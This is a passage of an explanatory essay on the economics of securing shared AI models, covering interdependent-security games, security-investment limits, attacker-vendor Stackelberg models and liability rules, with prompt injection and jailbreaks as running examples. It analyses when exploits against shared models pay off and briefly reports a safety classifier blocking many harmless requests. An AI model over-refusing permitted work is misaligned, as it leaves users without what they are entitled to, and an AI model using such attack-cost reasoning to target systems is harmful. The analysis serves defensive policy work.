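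Their example has two firms, but its numbers, read as thousands of dollars, apply equally well to two operators with connected assistants. An unprotected firm has a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 million through its own systems and a 10 per cent chance of losing the same amount through an unprotected partner. Protection costs $185,000 and removes the danger from the firm's own systems, but not from its partner. The table gives each firm's expected cost in thousands of dollars, with the first firm's cost listed first.

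| | Second firm protects itself | Second firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| First firm protects itself | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| First firm does not | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

A firm is better off buying protection if its partner has it, because its expected cost is then 185 with protection and 200 without. If the partner has none, those costs become 285 and 280, so the firm is better off not buying. Protection is worth less in this case because the firm may suffer the loss anyway, and a second loss in the same year adds nothing to the damage. Both firms would be better off if both bought protection, but each can reasonably refuse if it expects the other to refuse.

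In general, if *p* is the chance of a loss through a firm's own systems, *q* is the chance of a loss through its partner, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of protection, the firm should buy protection whatever its partner does when *c* is below *pL*(1 − *q*) ($180,000 here). It should never buy when *c* is above *pL* ($200,000 here). Between these values there are two equilibria, as with the $20,000 payments for the fix. Between $200,000 and $280,000 the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better without protection whatever the other does, although both would gain if both had it. Promises and reassurance can help when there are two equilibria, but they are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that trusts its partner completely still gains by not paying.

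Adding more firms makes little difference for airlines, since a bomb explodes only once and a given bag is less likely to reach any particular airline. A computer virus can copy itself to everyone, and so can the text of a prompt injection if one assistant passes it to others. A firm connected to *u* unprotected partners should then buy protection only if it costs less than

*pL*(1 − *q*)^*u*.

With the same numbers, this limit is $180,000 with one unprotected partner, about $77,500 with nine and about $6 with 99. The last figure assumes that every firm can infect every other directly, which few groups of operators would allow. But it shows why an operator whose assistant accepts messages from many unprotected strangers may decide that its own precautions are pointless.

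### How many firms does it take to move the rest?

Heal and Kunreuther looked for the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest. Suppose ten connected firms face the chances above and protection costs each of them $150,000. If none of them has it, none will buy it, because it is worth only $77,500 to each. If six buy it, the other four still will not, because each has three unprotected partners and protection is worth only about $146,000 to it. If seven buy it, protection is worth $162,000 to each of the remaining three, so they buy it too. Heal and Kunreuther prove that the smallest group that can lead the rest to invest is also the cheapest to pay for.

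A government could subsidise those seven, or fine firms that have no protection. In this example, a fine of just over $72,500 would make each firm buy protection even if it expected none of the others to, so no firm would have to pay the fine. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. Companies that run AI assistants could similarly refuse requests from any assistant that fails an agreed test.

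An insurer can give firms a reason to pay for protection if it covers enough of them. In the two-firm example with separate insurers, a firm that bought protection while the other did not would get at most $180,000 off its premium, less than the $185,000 cost of protection. A single insurer covering both could require each to buy protection and offer each $200,000 off. A common shock is especially dangerous to an insurer whose customers are concentrated, so in this case the insurer would have a reason to prevent one.

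Tipping doesn't work for every kind of shared defence. Heal and Kunreuther contrast airline security with research, where a firm that can learn from its rivals' discoveries has less reason to do its own research. Paying for tests of a shared model is more like research. If seven of the ten operators paid for testing, the other three would have less reason to pay. The $2 million fix therefore needed a rule that nobody gets it until everyone has paid.

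### How much should one operator spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend if it considers only its own losses. An attack on the firm succeeds with probability *v* if the firm spends nothing more, and *L* is the potential loss, already multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Spending *z* lowers the probability of success to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses *z* to maximise

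(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*,

so it should stop when the last dollar spent reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar spent on security reduces the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that enough spending can bring that probability arbitrarily close to zero but never to zero. For two broad families of curves that meet these conditions, they prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. An operator in the running example has an expected loss of $100,000, so its ceiling would be about $37,000. Suppose that spending *z* dollars divides its 10 per cent risk by 1 + *z*/25,000. It should then spend $25,000, which halves the risk, because each further dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

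The best amount to spend doesn't always grow with vulnerability. On one of the two families of curves, a system that is almost certain to be breached is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on protecting it. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability *v* is between about 10 and 70 per cent.

The 37 per cent figure is not a general rule, though people often repeat it as one. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a curve that meets almost the same conditions but puts the best amount to spend close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. He argued that a small change to the curve would satisfy the original conditions too. He could get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent by dropping a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness. Such high spending can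 make sense when a measure works completely or not at all. If $90,000 removes an expected loss of $100,000, the firm should spend the money. For the same reason, Kunreuther and Heal's firms can sensibly pay $185,000 to avoid an expected loss of $200,000.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) acknowledges these exceptions but reports that mathematicians have extended the 37 per cent result to many other curves. It also describes a later version of the economic model that includes losses to others. Counting those losses greatly changes the best amount to spend on protecting a shared AI model. If the spending in the example above went into the AI model itself and protected all 100 operators, the best amount would be $475,000 instead of $25,000, which would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent.

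### Where the assumptions fit AI poorly

Gordon and Loeb say they did not model a single investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks. A fix to a shared AI model is such an investment. They also leave out catastrophic losses, which a firm would reasonably pay more to avoid than the average loss suggests. In their model, spending reduces the chance of a breach but not the damage, whereas narrow permissions mainly limit the damage.

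Kunreuther and Heal assume that protection removes all danger from a firm's own systems, but no operator can buy such protection against prompt injection. A partial safeguard is worth less than the complete one in their formulas, so operators would buy it only at lower prices. Kunreuther and Heal also assume that everyone knows the probabilities, but nobody knows them for a jailbreak that hasn't been found yet.

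In Varian's analysis, all parties can supply the same kind of effort. With a hosted AI model, an operator can pay to find flaws but only the vendor can repair them, so even an operator willing to pay for everyone's defence would need the vendor's cooperation.

In all three models, the danger exists before the firm makes its decision. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, argues that a firm using AI largely creates its own danger when it decides how widely to use the system and what the system may touch. In Choi's model, the firm chooses the scope of deployment *α* and the security spending *d*, and earns

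(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)]*λαθ* − *d*.

Here *θ* is the capability of the AI, *μ* is how ready the organisation is to use it, and *λ* is how much damage a breach does. The fraction *α*/(*α* + *d*) is the chance of a breach. Capability appears in both the damage and benefit terms because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access before learning to contain them.

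If the firm chooses its security spending as well as it can, and *λθ* is greater than 1, the best scope works out at

*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*),

as long as this is positive. With *λ* = 4 and *μ* = 5, it falls from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and doesn't return to 3 until capability reaches 9. A better model can therefore lead a careful firm to use AI less for a while. The effect disappears if the firm can give a more capable system no more access than before. For the bank, the decision to let its assistant issue refunds may matter more than the amount it then spends on guarding it.

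### Do firms behave this way?

The evidence for the Gordon-Loeb model is thin. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, said the model had been tested and "at least partially confirmed" in several settings. But a strict test would measure how much each extra dollar of security reduces the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for finding these probabilities, and Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of their families of curves describes a real case. A firm that spends less than 37 per cent of its expected loss isn't necessarily following the model, since it may just be spending too little.

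Kunreuther and Heal cite laboratory studies of coordination games in general, which are relevant to how people choose between a good equilibrium and a bad one. Their own main evidence is the Lockerbie bombing. It shows that one airline's carelessness can endanger another, but it can't show that airlines neglected screening because they expected others to neglect it. The airlines may instead have underestimated the threat or disliked the delays.

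Choi cites surveys that are more directly about AI operators. One by the Cloud Security Alliance found that 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed, and only 22 per cent applied their access controls consistently. IBM found that 97 per cent of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. The IBM figure covers only organisations that had an incident, so it can't show how much the missing controls contributed to those incidents.

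Free-riding is a poor explanation for these results. Limiting an agent's privileges mainly protects the organisation that does it, so the models predict that organisations would do it even if nobody else did. Perhaps many of them don't know the risk, or find the controls too much trouble. Some may be waiting for a vendor fix, like the operators who skipped the $30,000 safeguard because they expected one. If so, getting operators to share the cost of a fix would solve only part of the problem.

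### Is checking AI a shared benefit too?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a broader claim about verification, meaning checking that AI systems did what people wanted. AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but checking it takes human time, which does not get cheaper at the same rate. They expect companies to use more and more unchecked work, because each company keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others. They want governments to treat verification tools, and the reliable data that checkers compare results with, as public goods. They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the two systems have the same blind spots and so make correlated errors.

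Operators have good reason to check their own use of a shared model, but too little reason to test the model itself. Suppose the bank can spend $8,000 on reviewing its assistant's refunds and thereby lower its own chance of a $1 million loss by one percentage point. The review saves the bank $10,000 on average, so it has reason to pay. Now suppose that a thorough test of the underlying model costs $300,000 and, once the vendor has repaired what the test finds, lowers the chance of such a loss by one percentage point for each of the 100 operators. The test saves the operators $1 million in total, but the bank's share is only $10,000, far less than the test costs.

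Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about AI agents that can infect one another. Operators that decide separately spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far a failure can spread. Neither paper measures what operators spend, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

Even an operator that does test the model may not help the others. If the bank finds a weakness, it can narrow its assistant's permissions and tell nobody. That protects the bank, but the vendor learns nothing and the other 99 operators remain exposed.

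## How do attackers and vendors respond to each other?

The running example uses a fixed 10 per cent chance of a loss for each operator, but the real chance depends on what attackers choose to attack. They give up on a target when breaking it would cost more than they would gain, and they work harder on one that has become more valuable. A vendor therefore has to judge a defence by how attackers will respond to it.

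### Moving first

Economists study such situations as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side (the leader) commits to a plan and the other (the follower) sees it and chooses its best response. For example, a vendor might hire enough staff to fix any reported jailbreak within a week and publish its repair times. Attackers could then work out whether a new jailbreak would last long enough to be worth finding.

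A leader can gain by committing first, even to an option it would otherwise avoid. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which each side has two options. The table shows the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower picks C | Follower picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks A | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader picks A, which gives it more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and picks C, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to B first, the follower does better with D, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to a coin toss between A and B. The follower then expects 0.5 from either option, and if it picks D, the leader gets 2.5 on average.

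In the standard security game, the attacker observes the defender's plan and then picks a single target. Police at Los Angeles airport used a program based on such games to randomise their road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals used another to choose which flights to board. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes adapting the standard game to AI oversight.

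These assumptions fit AI models imperfectly. Attackers can probe a hosted model's filters by sending it text, but they can't see how closely the vendor watches its logs. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, the defender's best plan against an attacker who can observe it is also a sound plan against one who can't. But the result can fail when attackers can hit several targets at once, as they can with a shared exploit.

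### When is an exploit worth making?

Suppose it costs $500,000 to find a working exploit against a model, counting failed attempts, and each operator reached is worth $10,000 to the attacker. (The operator may lose far more, since stolen records that sell for $10,000 could cost a bank $1 million to deal with.) If 100 operators use one model, the exploit earns $1 million and is worth finding. If they divide equally among four unrelated models, an exploit against one model reaches only 25 and earns $250,000, so a profit-seeking attacker won't bother.

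This protection depends on the models being unrelated. If the exploit also works on a fraction *t* of the other 75 operators, attacking pays when

$10,000 × (25 + 75*t*) > $500,000,

which is true once *t* exceeds one third.

| Arrangement | Operators reached | Profit if the search costs $500,000 | Profit if it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Four unrelated models | 25 | −$250,000 | $150,000 |
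| Four models, exploit transfers to a third of the rest | 50 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Four models, exploit transfers to two thirds of the rest | 75 | $250,000 | $650,000 |

If the cost of a search falls to $100,000, four models no longer deter attackers, who can break all four for $400,000 and keep $600,000. The operators would need more than ten unrelated models to make every attack unprofitable, and the market may not have that many.

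*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives reasons to expect such a fall. Most of the work of developing an exploit is the same however many people use the target, so attackers have concentrated on widely used systems. AI agents that find and test flaws cheaply could make obscure systems worth attacking too. An operator that chose an unusual model because attackers ignored it would then lose that protection.

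A single shared model can also deter attackers, but only if finding a vulnerability in it costs them more than $1 million, compared with $250,000 for each of the four models. Pooling the four security budgets may not raise the cost that far, since each extra dollar of testing tends to find less than the one before.

Operators can also reduce what an attacker stands to gain. If 51 of the 100 operators have permissions so narrow that the attacker gains nothing from exploiting them, the other 49 are worth only $490,000, and the attacker gives up on all 100. The 49 are protected without narrowing their own permissions, so this is another opportunity for free-riding.

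### Can a vendor deter attackers by finding flaws quickly?

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows that a defender who keeps testing and repairing an AI system will eventually finish if four conditions hold. The conditions are that the number of possible attacks is finite, each unresolved attack always has some minimum chance of discovery, every discovered attack gets an effective repair, and later updates don't undo earlier repairs. With 1,000 possible attacks and at least a 5 per cent chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure that none remains.

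Vendors can fix all the known attacks much sooner if each repair covers a whole family of them. Suppose there are 100 attacks and each round tests one at random. If each repair fixes only the attack tested, fixing all 100 takes about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks form ten families of ten and each repair covers a family, it takes about 29 rounds.

But the number of possible attacks may keep growing, for example as models accept longer conversations. The defender then eventually blocks each attack, but at any moment some attack may still work. The defender can only hope that looking for it isn't worth the effort, so Majumdar and Chavan use a Stackelberg game.

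The defender moves first and chooses two rates. The discovery rate *m* is how quickly it finds and neutralises a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. The repair rate *μ* is how quickly it ends an attack that has begun. The attacker observes both and chooses how much effort *a* to put into searching. Each unit of effort costs *c* and adds *r* to the attacker's own discovery rate, and a working exploit earns *v* for each unit of time it lasts. Both sides race to find the flaw, and the attacker wins with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). A win is worth *v*/*μ* on average, so the attacker's expected profit is

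(*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

The first bit of effort brings the best return, because each further bit raises the chance of winning by less. If even the first isn't worth its cost, the attacker does nothing. This happens when

*mμ* ≥ *vr*/*c*.

Suppose a unit of search costs $20,000 and would find the flaw in ten weeks on average, and a working exploit earns $50,000 a week. Attackers won't search if the defender's average discovery time multiplied by its average repair time, both in weeks, is no more than four. This holds if discovery and repair each take two weeks, or if discovery takes eight weeks and repair takes half a week. If discovery takes two weeks but repair takes four, searching becomes profitable, and the attacker succeeds 29 per cent of the time.

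A model becomes more valuable to attack as more operators use it. If attacking 100 operators earns four times as much as attacking 25, *v* is four times as large, and the defender must find and fix flaws twice as fast to deter the same attacker. But under Majumdar and Chavan's formula for the cheapest way to deter an attack, quadrupling *v* only doubles the cost for a defender starting with little capability. One vendor protecting 100 operators would then pay half as much as four vendors protecting 25 each would pay in total. This favours one shared model, whereas the simple entry calculation favoured several.

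Deterrence can still cost the defender more than it saves. In the paper's main numerical example, an attack costs the defender 8 units of money per unit of time, and deterrence is worth buying only if raising the discovery rate by one costs no more than 1. If the vendor bears only a quarter of the loss and the operators bear the rest, that limit falls to 0.25. So a vendor might not deter attackers even when its customers would gain far more than deterrence costs.

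Faster repair can help even when it doesn't deter attackers. In one comparison with cheap attacks, the attacker succeeds 58 per cent of the time whether the defender improves discovery alone or both discovery and repair. But improving both cuts the expected time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25 units.

The evidence for these results comes from proofs and simulations with illustrative numbers. Majumdar and Chavan checked their solutions on 300 random settings, and their simulated attacks closely matched the formulas. This supports the algebra, but it can't show how attackers behave. Their assumptions about repair are also optimistic for language models, whose repairs are often partial and don't always last. Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge both problems and suggest testing every update against all recorded attacks and against harmless requests that the model must still allow.

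### What if attackers adapt to the defence?

In Majumdar and Chavan's game, attackers can search harder, but they can't make the defence less effective. In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), attackers can weaken the defence, for example by studying how to evade a good detector that a vendor has installed. Bono calls the share of a defence's effectiveness lost this way the "adversarial discount".

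In his formula, the chance of a breach is

*q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*)),

where *q*₀ is the chance before either side invests in AI, and *d* is the defender's investment. The factor *s* measures how well the defender can gather and use warning signs. As the attacker invests, *h* rises from 1 because attacks become more powerful, and *δ* falls because each unit of defence does less.

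In the invented example below, *q*₀ is 20 per cent, and the attacker's investment raises *h* to 1.5 and halves *δ*. The strength of the defence is *δds* before the attacker invests.

| Strength of the defence | Chance of a breach if the attacker doesn't invest | If the attacker invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 27% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 11% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 7.0% |

A defence of strength 4 would keep the chance of a breach at 7 per cent if attackers couldn't erode it. Because they can, the defender needs strength 8 for the same result. Defence still helps a great deal, but a vendor that tests its defence only against last year's attacks will overestimate how well it works.

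More defence also gives attackers more to erode, which raises the return on their investment. In Bono's simulations, a moderate defence can therefore lead attackers to invest more, while a stronger one makes them cut back. He proves that this arms race has at most one outcome in which both sides invest, provided that attackers get diminishing returns and can't erode a defence too quickly. Unlike the Stackelberg games, his main model has no leader, and each side responds to the other until neither wants to change its investment.

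His central result concerns defenders that must watch many places at once, such as an assistant's email, file search and web browsing. If a fixed capacity to analyse warning signs is split among *N* such places, the attacker's relative advantage from the first unit of investment is multiplied by

*N* / (1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)),

where *γ* measures how far a warning in one place helps detection in the others. With ten places, the multiplier is 10 if warnings don't carry over and 1 if they carry over fully. Even at *γ* = 0.5 it is only about 1.8, so a partial connection brings most of the benefit.

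Bono doesn't estimate these quantities from real attacks. He notes that connecting warnings does little to stop a compromised supplier from passing an attack to its customers, though it can help detect what the attacker does next. An operator that installed the malicious LiteLLM release was one such customer.

### Why might a vendor do less than it could?

In the work discussed so far, the vendor wants to prevent losses. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) instead describes a vendor that mainly wants to make sales and avoid penalties.

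The game is between a vendor and an operator, with no attacker. The vendor chooses how much to spend on mitigation, which lowers the chance of harm, and how auditable to make its model, meaning how easily others can check it. The operator then decides whether to adopt the model and how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, evidence may come to light, which is more likely when the model is auditable and the operator monitors it. That evidence exposes the vendor to penalties and helps the operator recover some of its loss.

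*Switching costs* are what an operator must pay to move to another vendor, including for new tests, new instructions and rewritten connectors. If moving costs the bank $300,000 and a safer model would save it $80,000 a year, the bank needs nearly four years to recover the money. This weakens its threat to leave and its bargaining position when it complains. Burnat and Davidson assume that higher switching costs reduce how much an operator can recover with its evidence. The operator therefore monitors less, so the vendor faces a lower risk of penalties and spends less on mitigation.

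The vendor makes its model exactly as auditable as customers require before they buy, because going further would cost money and produce more evidence against the vendor. The result is "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but spends too little on preventing harm.

The paper's worked example starts with a 60 per cent chance of harm and a required auditability of 0.2. With a switching cost of 1, the operator keeps half of its normal ability to recover losses, and with a switching cost of 9 it keeps a tenth.

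| Setting | Auditability | Monitoring | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost 9, no independent audits | 0.2 | 0.03 | 37% |
| Switching cost 1, no independent audits | 0.2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| Switching cost 1, strong independent audits | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |

An outsider who read only the vendor's documentation could not tell the three settings apart. Most of the improvement comes from audits. In this example, independent audits less than half as strong as those in the last row would eliminate harm at any switching cost. But this result holds only because Burnat and Davidson assume that enough mitigation always eliminates harm, and no vendor can eliminate the harm from prompt injection.

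They predict that operators tied closely to one vendor will monitor less, and that their vendors will mitigate less, even while formal compliance holds steady. They also predict that giving independent testers more access will increase mitigation and narrow the gap between the performance vendors report and what outsiders measure. Making it easier to switch vendors should help most where operators have a lot to lose and know how to monitor.

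Nobody appears to have tested these predictions. Burnat and Davidson suggest comparing operators before and after a change of vendor or a new rule on access, but they warn that industries with stricter rules may also be riskier to begin with. Their game has only one vendor and one round, and the operator never drops the model after adopting it. A real vendor might lose customers after a bad incident, which would give it another reason to invest in mitigation, but it might also attract more attacks if it neglected its defences.

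### Attackers who don't want money

Splitting operators among four models deters an attacker who needs to reach at least 50 of them, but not a state-backed group that values one particular bank's files at $2 million. Majumdar and Chavan's condition still applies if *v* stands for whatever such a group wants, but for a prize worth 100 times as much, discovery and repair must each be ten times as fast. Bono accepts that attackers with very high stakes probably won't leave, and expects a good defence to push them toward simpler and less powerful methods.

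A better defence can also encourage attackers to develop new methods, as *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) shows for mobile networks. Suppose a capable attacker earns $400,000 with a familiar method and could earn $600,000 with a new one. The attacker would then spend up to $200,000 to develop the new method. If a defence cuts the familiar method's earnings to $100,000, many less capable attackers give up, but the capable one would now spend up to $500,000 on development.

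A defender that doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces can assign a probability to each kind. *VCAO* (2026) does this to plan a search for flaws in operating systems, with separate payoffs for persistent groups, opportunists and insiders. The quality of the plan depends on how accurate those probabilities are, and defenders have little evidence about the rarest and most dangerous attackers.

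*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a worst-case attacker, who wants to do as much damage as possible and ignores the cost. In this scenario, an AI company decides when to release a model that helps people find flaws in ordinary software, and a defender and an attacker then race to use it. When both sides got each new model at the same time, attacks were about a quarter more frequent with Claude Mythos Preview than with GPT-4o, but the defender's losses barely changed. When the defender got Mythos first, its losses were 28 per cent lower than with a simultaneous release.

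Equal access doesn't help the defender much, because the defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. A vendor repairing its own hosted model may fare better because it doesn't have to wait for installation. Five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated what each model can do, so the percentages are rough.

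### Flaws that only one side is looking for

Majumdar and Chavan assume that attackers and vendors are racing to find the same flaw. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a study of programmes that pay people to report flaws, gives two reasons to doubt this. The research organisation RAND found that attackers and defenders rarely discover the same flaws, partly because they look for different ones with different techniques. Another study found systematic differences between the flaws attackers exploit and those outside researchers report. If only half of a vendor's testing covers the kinds of flaw attackers look for, its useful discovery rate is half what it appears to be, and it must repair flaws twice as fast to deter the same attacker.

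Attackers may not need new flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that Google counted 90 previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, but argues that known flaws and slow patching remain central to attacks on companies. Prompt injection may be an extreme case, since an attacker needs only a new wording or a careless operator. If so, finding flaws faster would help defenders less than limiting what a successful attack can do.

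### Operators with different stakes

Whether an attack is profitable also depends on how value is spread among operators. Suppose two of the 100 operators are banks worth $255,000 each to an attacker, and the other 98 are shops worth $5,000 each. The total is still $1 million. If the operators divide equally among four unrelated models and both banks choose the same one, an exploit for that model earns $625,000, which is more than the $500,000 cost of finding it. If the banks choose different models, no exploit earns more than $375,000. Deterring attackers therefore requires the most valuable operators to avoid sharing a model, as well as diversity across the whole market.

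Majumdar and Chavan's game and Burnat and Davidson's each have only one operator, so they can't represent this. Bono discusses many defenders, though he says he hasn't formally derived his argument. He expects companies to spend too much on their own protection, because each company's defence mostly sends the attacker to someone else. That seems right for burglars, who can rob only one house at a time, but not for an attacker whose exploit works against many companies. If the bank protects itself, the airline may even be safer, because the exploit is now worth less.

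## How do liability rules change who takes precautions?

Liability rules can make a vendor pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its customers. In the running example, the vendor has no financial reason to spend $2 million a year on a fix that would save the operators $8 million, because it gets none of the savings. If it had to compensate every operator that lost money through the flaw, the fix would save the vendor that $8 million instead. But this works only if the vendor can pay and the operators can prove their claims, and operators that expect compensation may become careless.

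### Strict liability and negligence

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares two basic rules. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they took less than *due care*, the level of care courts require. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

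Suppose an injurer spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, and *h* is the harm. The best level of care minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both its precautions and the harm, so it chooses the level of precaution that minimizes their total cost. Negligence leads to the same choice if courts set due care at that level. An injurer that spends less has to pay for the harm, and spending more doesn't reduce its liability any further.

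The victim can often help prevent the accident too. If the victim spends *y* on precautions, the aim is to minimise *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*. Strict liability alone then fails, because a victim who gets full compensation has no reason to spend anything. Courts can restore the incentive with a defence of *contributory negligence*, under which the injurer owes nothing to a victim who took less than due care. Shavell shows that both parties take the right amount of care under strict liability with this defence, and also under the usual forms of negligence, including *comparative negligence*, which divides the loss if both parties were careless. All these results require courts to set the standards of care correctly.

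### The rules applied to 100 operators

Suppose each operator can pay $5,000 a year for a simple safeguard, such as a daily limit on refunds, that halves the operator's remaining risk. After the vendor's fix, the safeguard cuts an operator's chance of a $1 million loss from 2 to 1 per cent, which reduces its expected loss by $10,000. The table shows the yearly costs under each rule, including expected losses, if the vendor cannot charge more for a safer model.

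| Rule | Vendor makes the fix | Operators buy the safeguard | Vendor's cost | Operators' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Yes | $0 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Strict liability | Yes | No | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence | Yes | Yes | $3 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $2 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |

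Under strict liability, the vendor makes the fix because it would otherwise owe $10 million a year. But each operator is compensated for its losses whether or not it takes precautions, so it won't spend $5,000 on a safeguard that would prevent $10,000 of losses. If the vendor can use contributory negligence as a defence, an operator without the safeguard would bear its own expected loss of $20,000, so it spends the $5,000. A negligence rule leads to the same precautions by the vendor and operators, but leaves the remaining losses with the operators.

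Real operators would probably still have some reason to be careful even under plain strict liability, since compensation rarely makes up for lost customers and weeks of disruption. The defence could also backfire if courts set the standard of care too high. Suppose a court decided that a careful operator must test the model itself, at a cost of $60,000 a year. Without the vendor's fix, buying the $5,000 safeguard and bearing the remaining risk would cost an operator $55,000 in total, so operators would choose that instead. All of them would then fall short of the standard, and the vendor would owe nothing and skip the fix.

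### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

An older idea is to put the loss on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Shavell traces it to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 work. Suppose the vendor could remove a flaw completely for $2 million, or each operator could do so for itself for $30,000. If there are 100 operators, they would have to spend $3 million in total, so the vendor is the least-cost avoider. If there are only 50, they would spend $1.5 million, and the loss should stay with them. The case for making the vendor pay therefore gets stronger as more operators share the flaw.

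The idea of a least-cost avoider assumes, as Shavell points out, that either party can prevent the accident alone. This may be true of an ordinary bug, but of few weaknesses in a model's learned behaviour. In the running example, the best result needs both the fix and the safeguards, and looking for a single avoider would miss the safeguards.

### What negligence leaves out

Courts need more information to apply negligence than strict liability. Under strict liability, a court measures the harm and, where a defence depends on it, the operator's care. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care the vendor took and how much it should have taken. For a language model, that means deciding how much retraining was enough, when no test can show that a weakness is gone. Shavell notes that courts' mistakes can lead injurers to take too much care. A vendor afraid of such mistakes might block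 many harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did after the Fable 5 incident.

Courts also judge how carefully people do something, but rarely how much of it they do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first analysed this difference. Suppose a shop considers a new use for its assistant that would earn $8,000 a year. Even with every reasonable precaution, it would leave a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss to the shop's customers, which is $10,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, neither the shop nor the vendor has to pay for that harm if both have taken due care, so the shop goes ahead. Under strict liability, one of them would have to take the $10,000 into account, and the new use would no longer be worthwhile.

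Victims can also engage in too much risky activity. Under strict liability with contributory negligence, an operator that takes due care recovers its losses, so it has no reason to limit how many tasks it gives the assistant. Shavell proves that no rule based only on care can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity.

Shavell (2008), in a shorter survey also called *Liability for Accidents*, adds that research and development can fall outside the negligence standard too. A court can check whether a vendor retrained its model after a warning, but it can hardly say how much the vendor should have spent looking for a new kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart. Strict liability would give vendors a reason to do that research without a court having to judge it.

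Strict liability is likely to produce more claims, though, and Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, legal costs would add $2 million a year to the $4 million total for plain strict liability, which would make plain strict liability worse than no liability. With the contributory negligence defence, they would add only $1 million, and the total of $4.5 million would still be lower than without liability. Negligence should produce fewer claims, but each would cost more because the court has to examine how careful the vendor was.

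Some losses are too small to sue over. If 10,000 operators each lost $5,000 through a shared flaw, the total would be $50 million. But if a lawsuit costs $20,000, none of them would sue alone, and the vendor would have no reason to prevent the losses unless the operators could sue together.

DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), a literature review, found little sign of consensus among specialists on whether negligence or product liability should apply to ordinary software.

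### What if the contract caps the vendor's liability?

Suppose the vendor's contract caps its liability at $10,000 per operator. The fix would then lower the vendor's expected payments from $100,000 to $20,000 a year, saving $80,000, far less than the $2 million it costs. The cap would have to be at least $250,000 per operator for the fix to pay for itself.

Operators may have a sensible reason to accept a low cap. If one operator negotiates full liability from the vendor, the fix becomes worth only about $79,000 more to the vendor, too little to change its decision. Without the fix, the extra cover would cost the vendor an average of $99,000 a year, and it would presumably charge the operator at least that much. At least 25 of the 100 operators would have to negotiate full liability before the fix paid for itself, and the rest would then get a safer model for nothing. Operators can therefore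 free-ride on each other's contracts, just as they can on a shared payment for the fix.

### What if the vendor can't pay?

Shavell calls an injurer's inability to pay for the harm it causes the *judgment-proof problem*. Suppose the vendor has no liability cap but owns only $20 million. If the operators' losses are independent, it can nearly always pay, so the fix saves it nearly $8 million a year on average. If one exploit hits all 100 operators at once, they claim $100 million, but the vendor can pay only $20 million. The fix then lowers its chance of losing $20 million from 10 to 2 per cent, which saves it $1.6 million a year on average, too little to justify the fix.

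The operators' expected losses are the same in both cases, but liability works only when the losses are independent. In a common shock, the fix is worth

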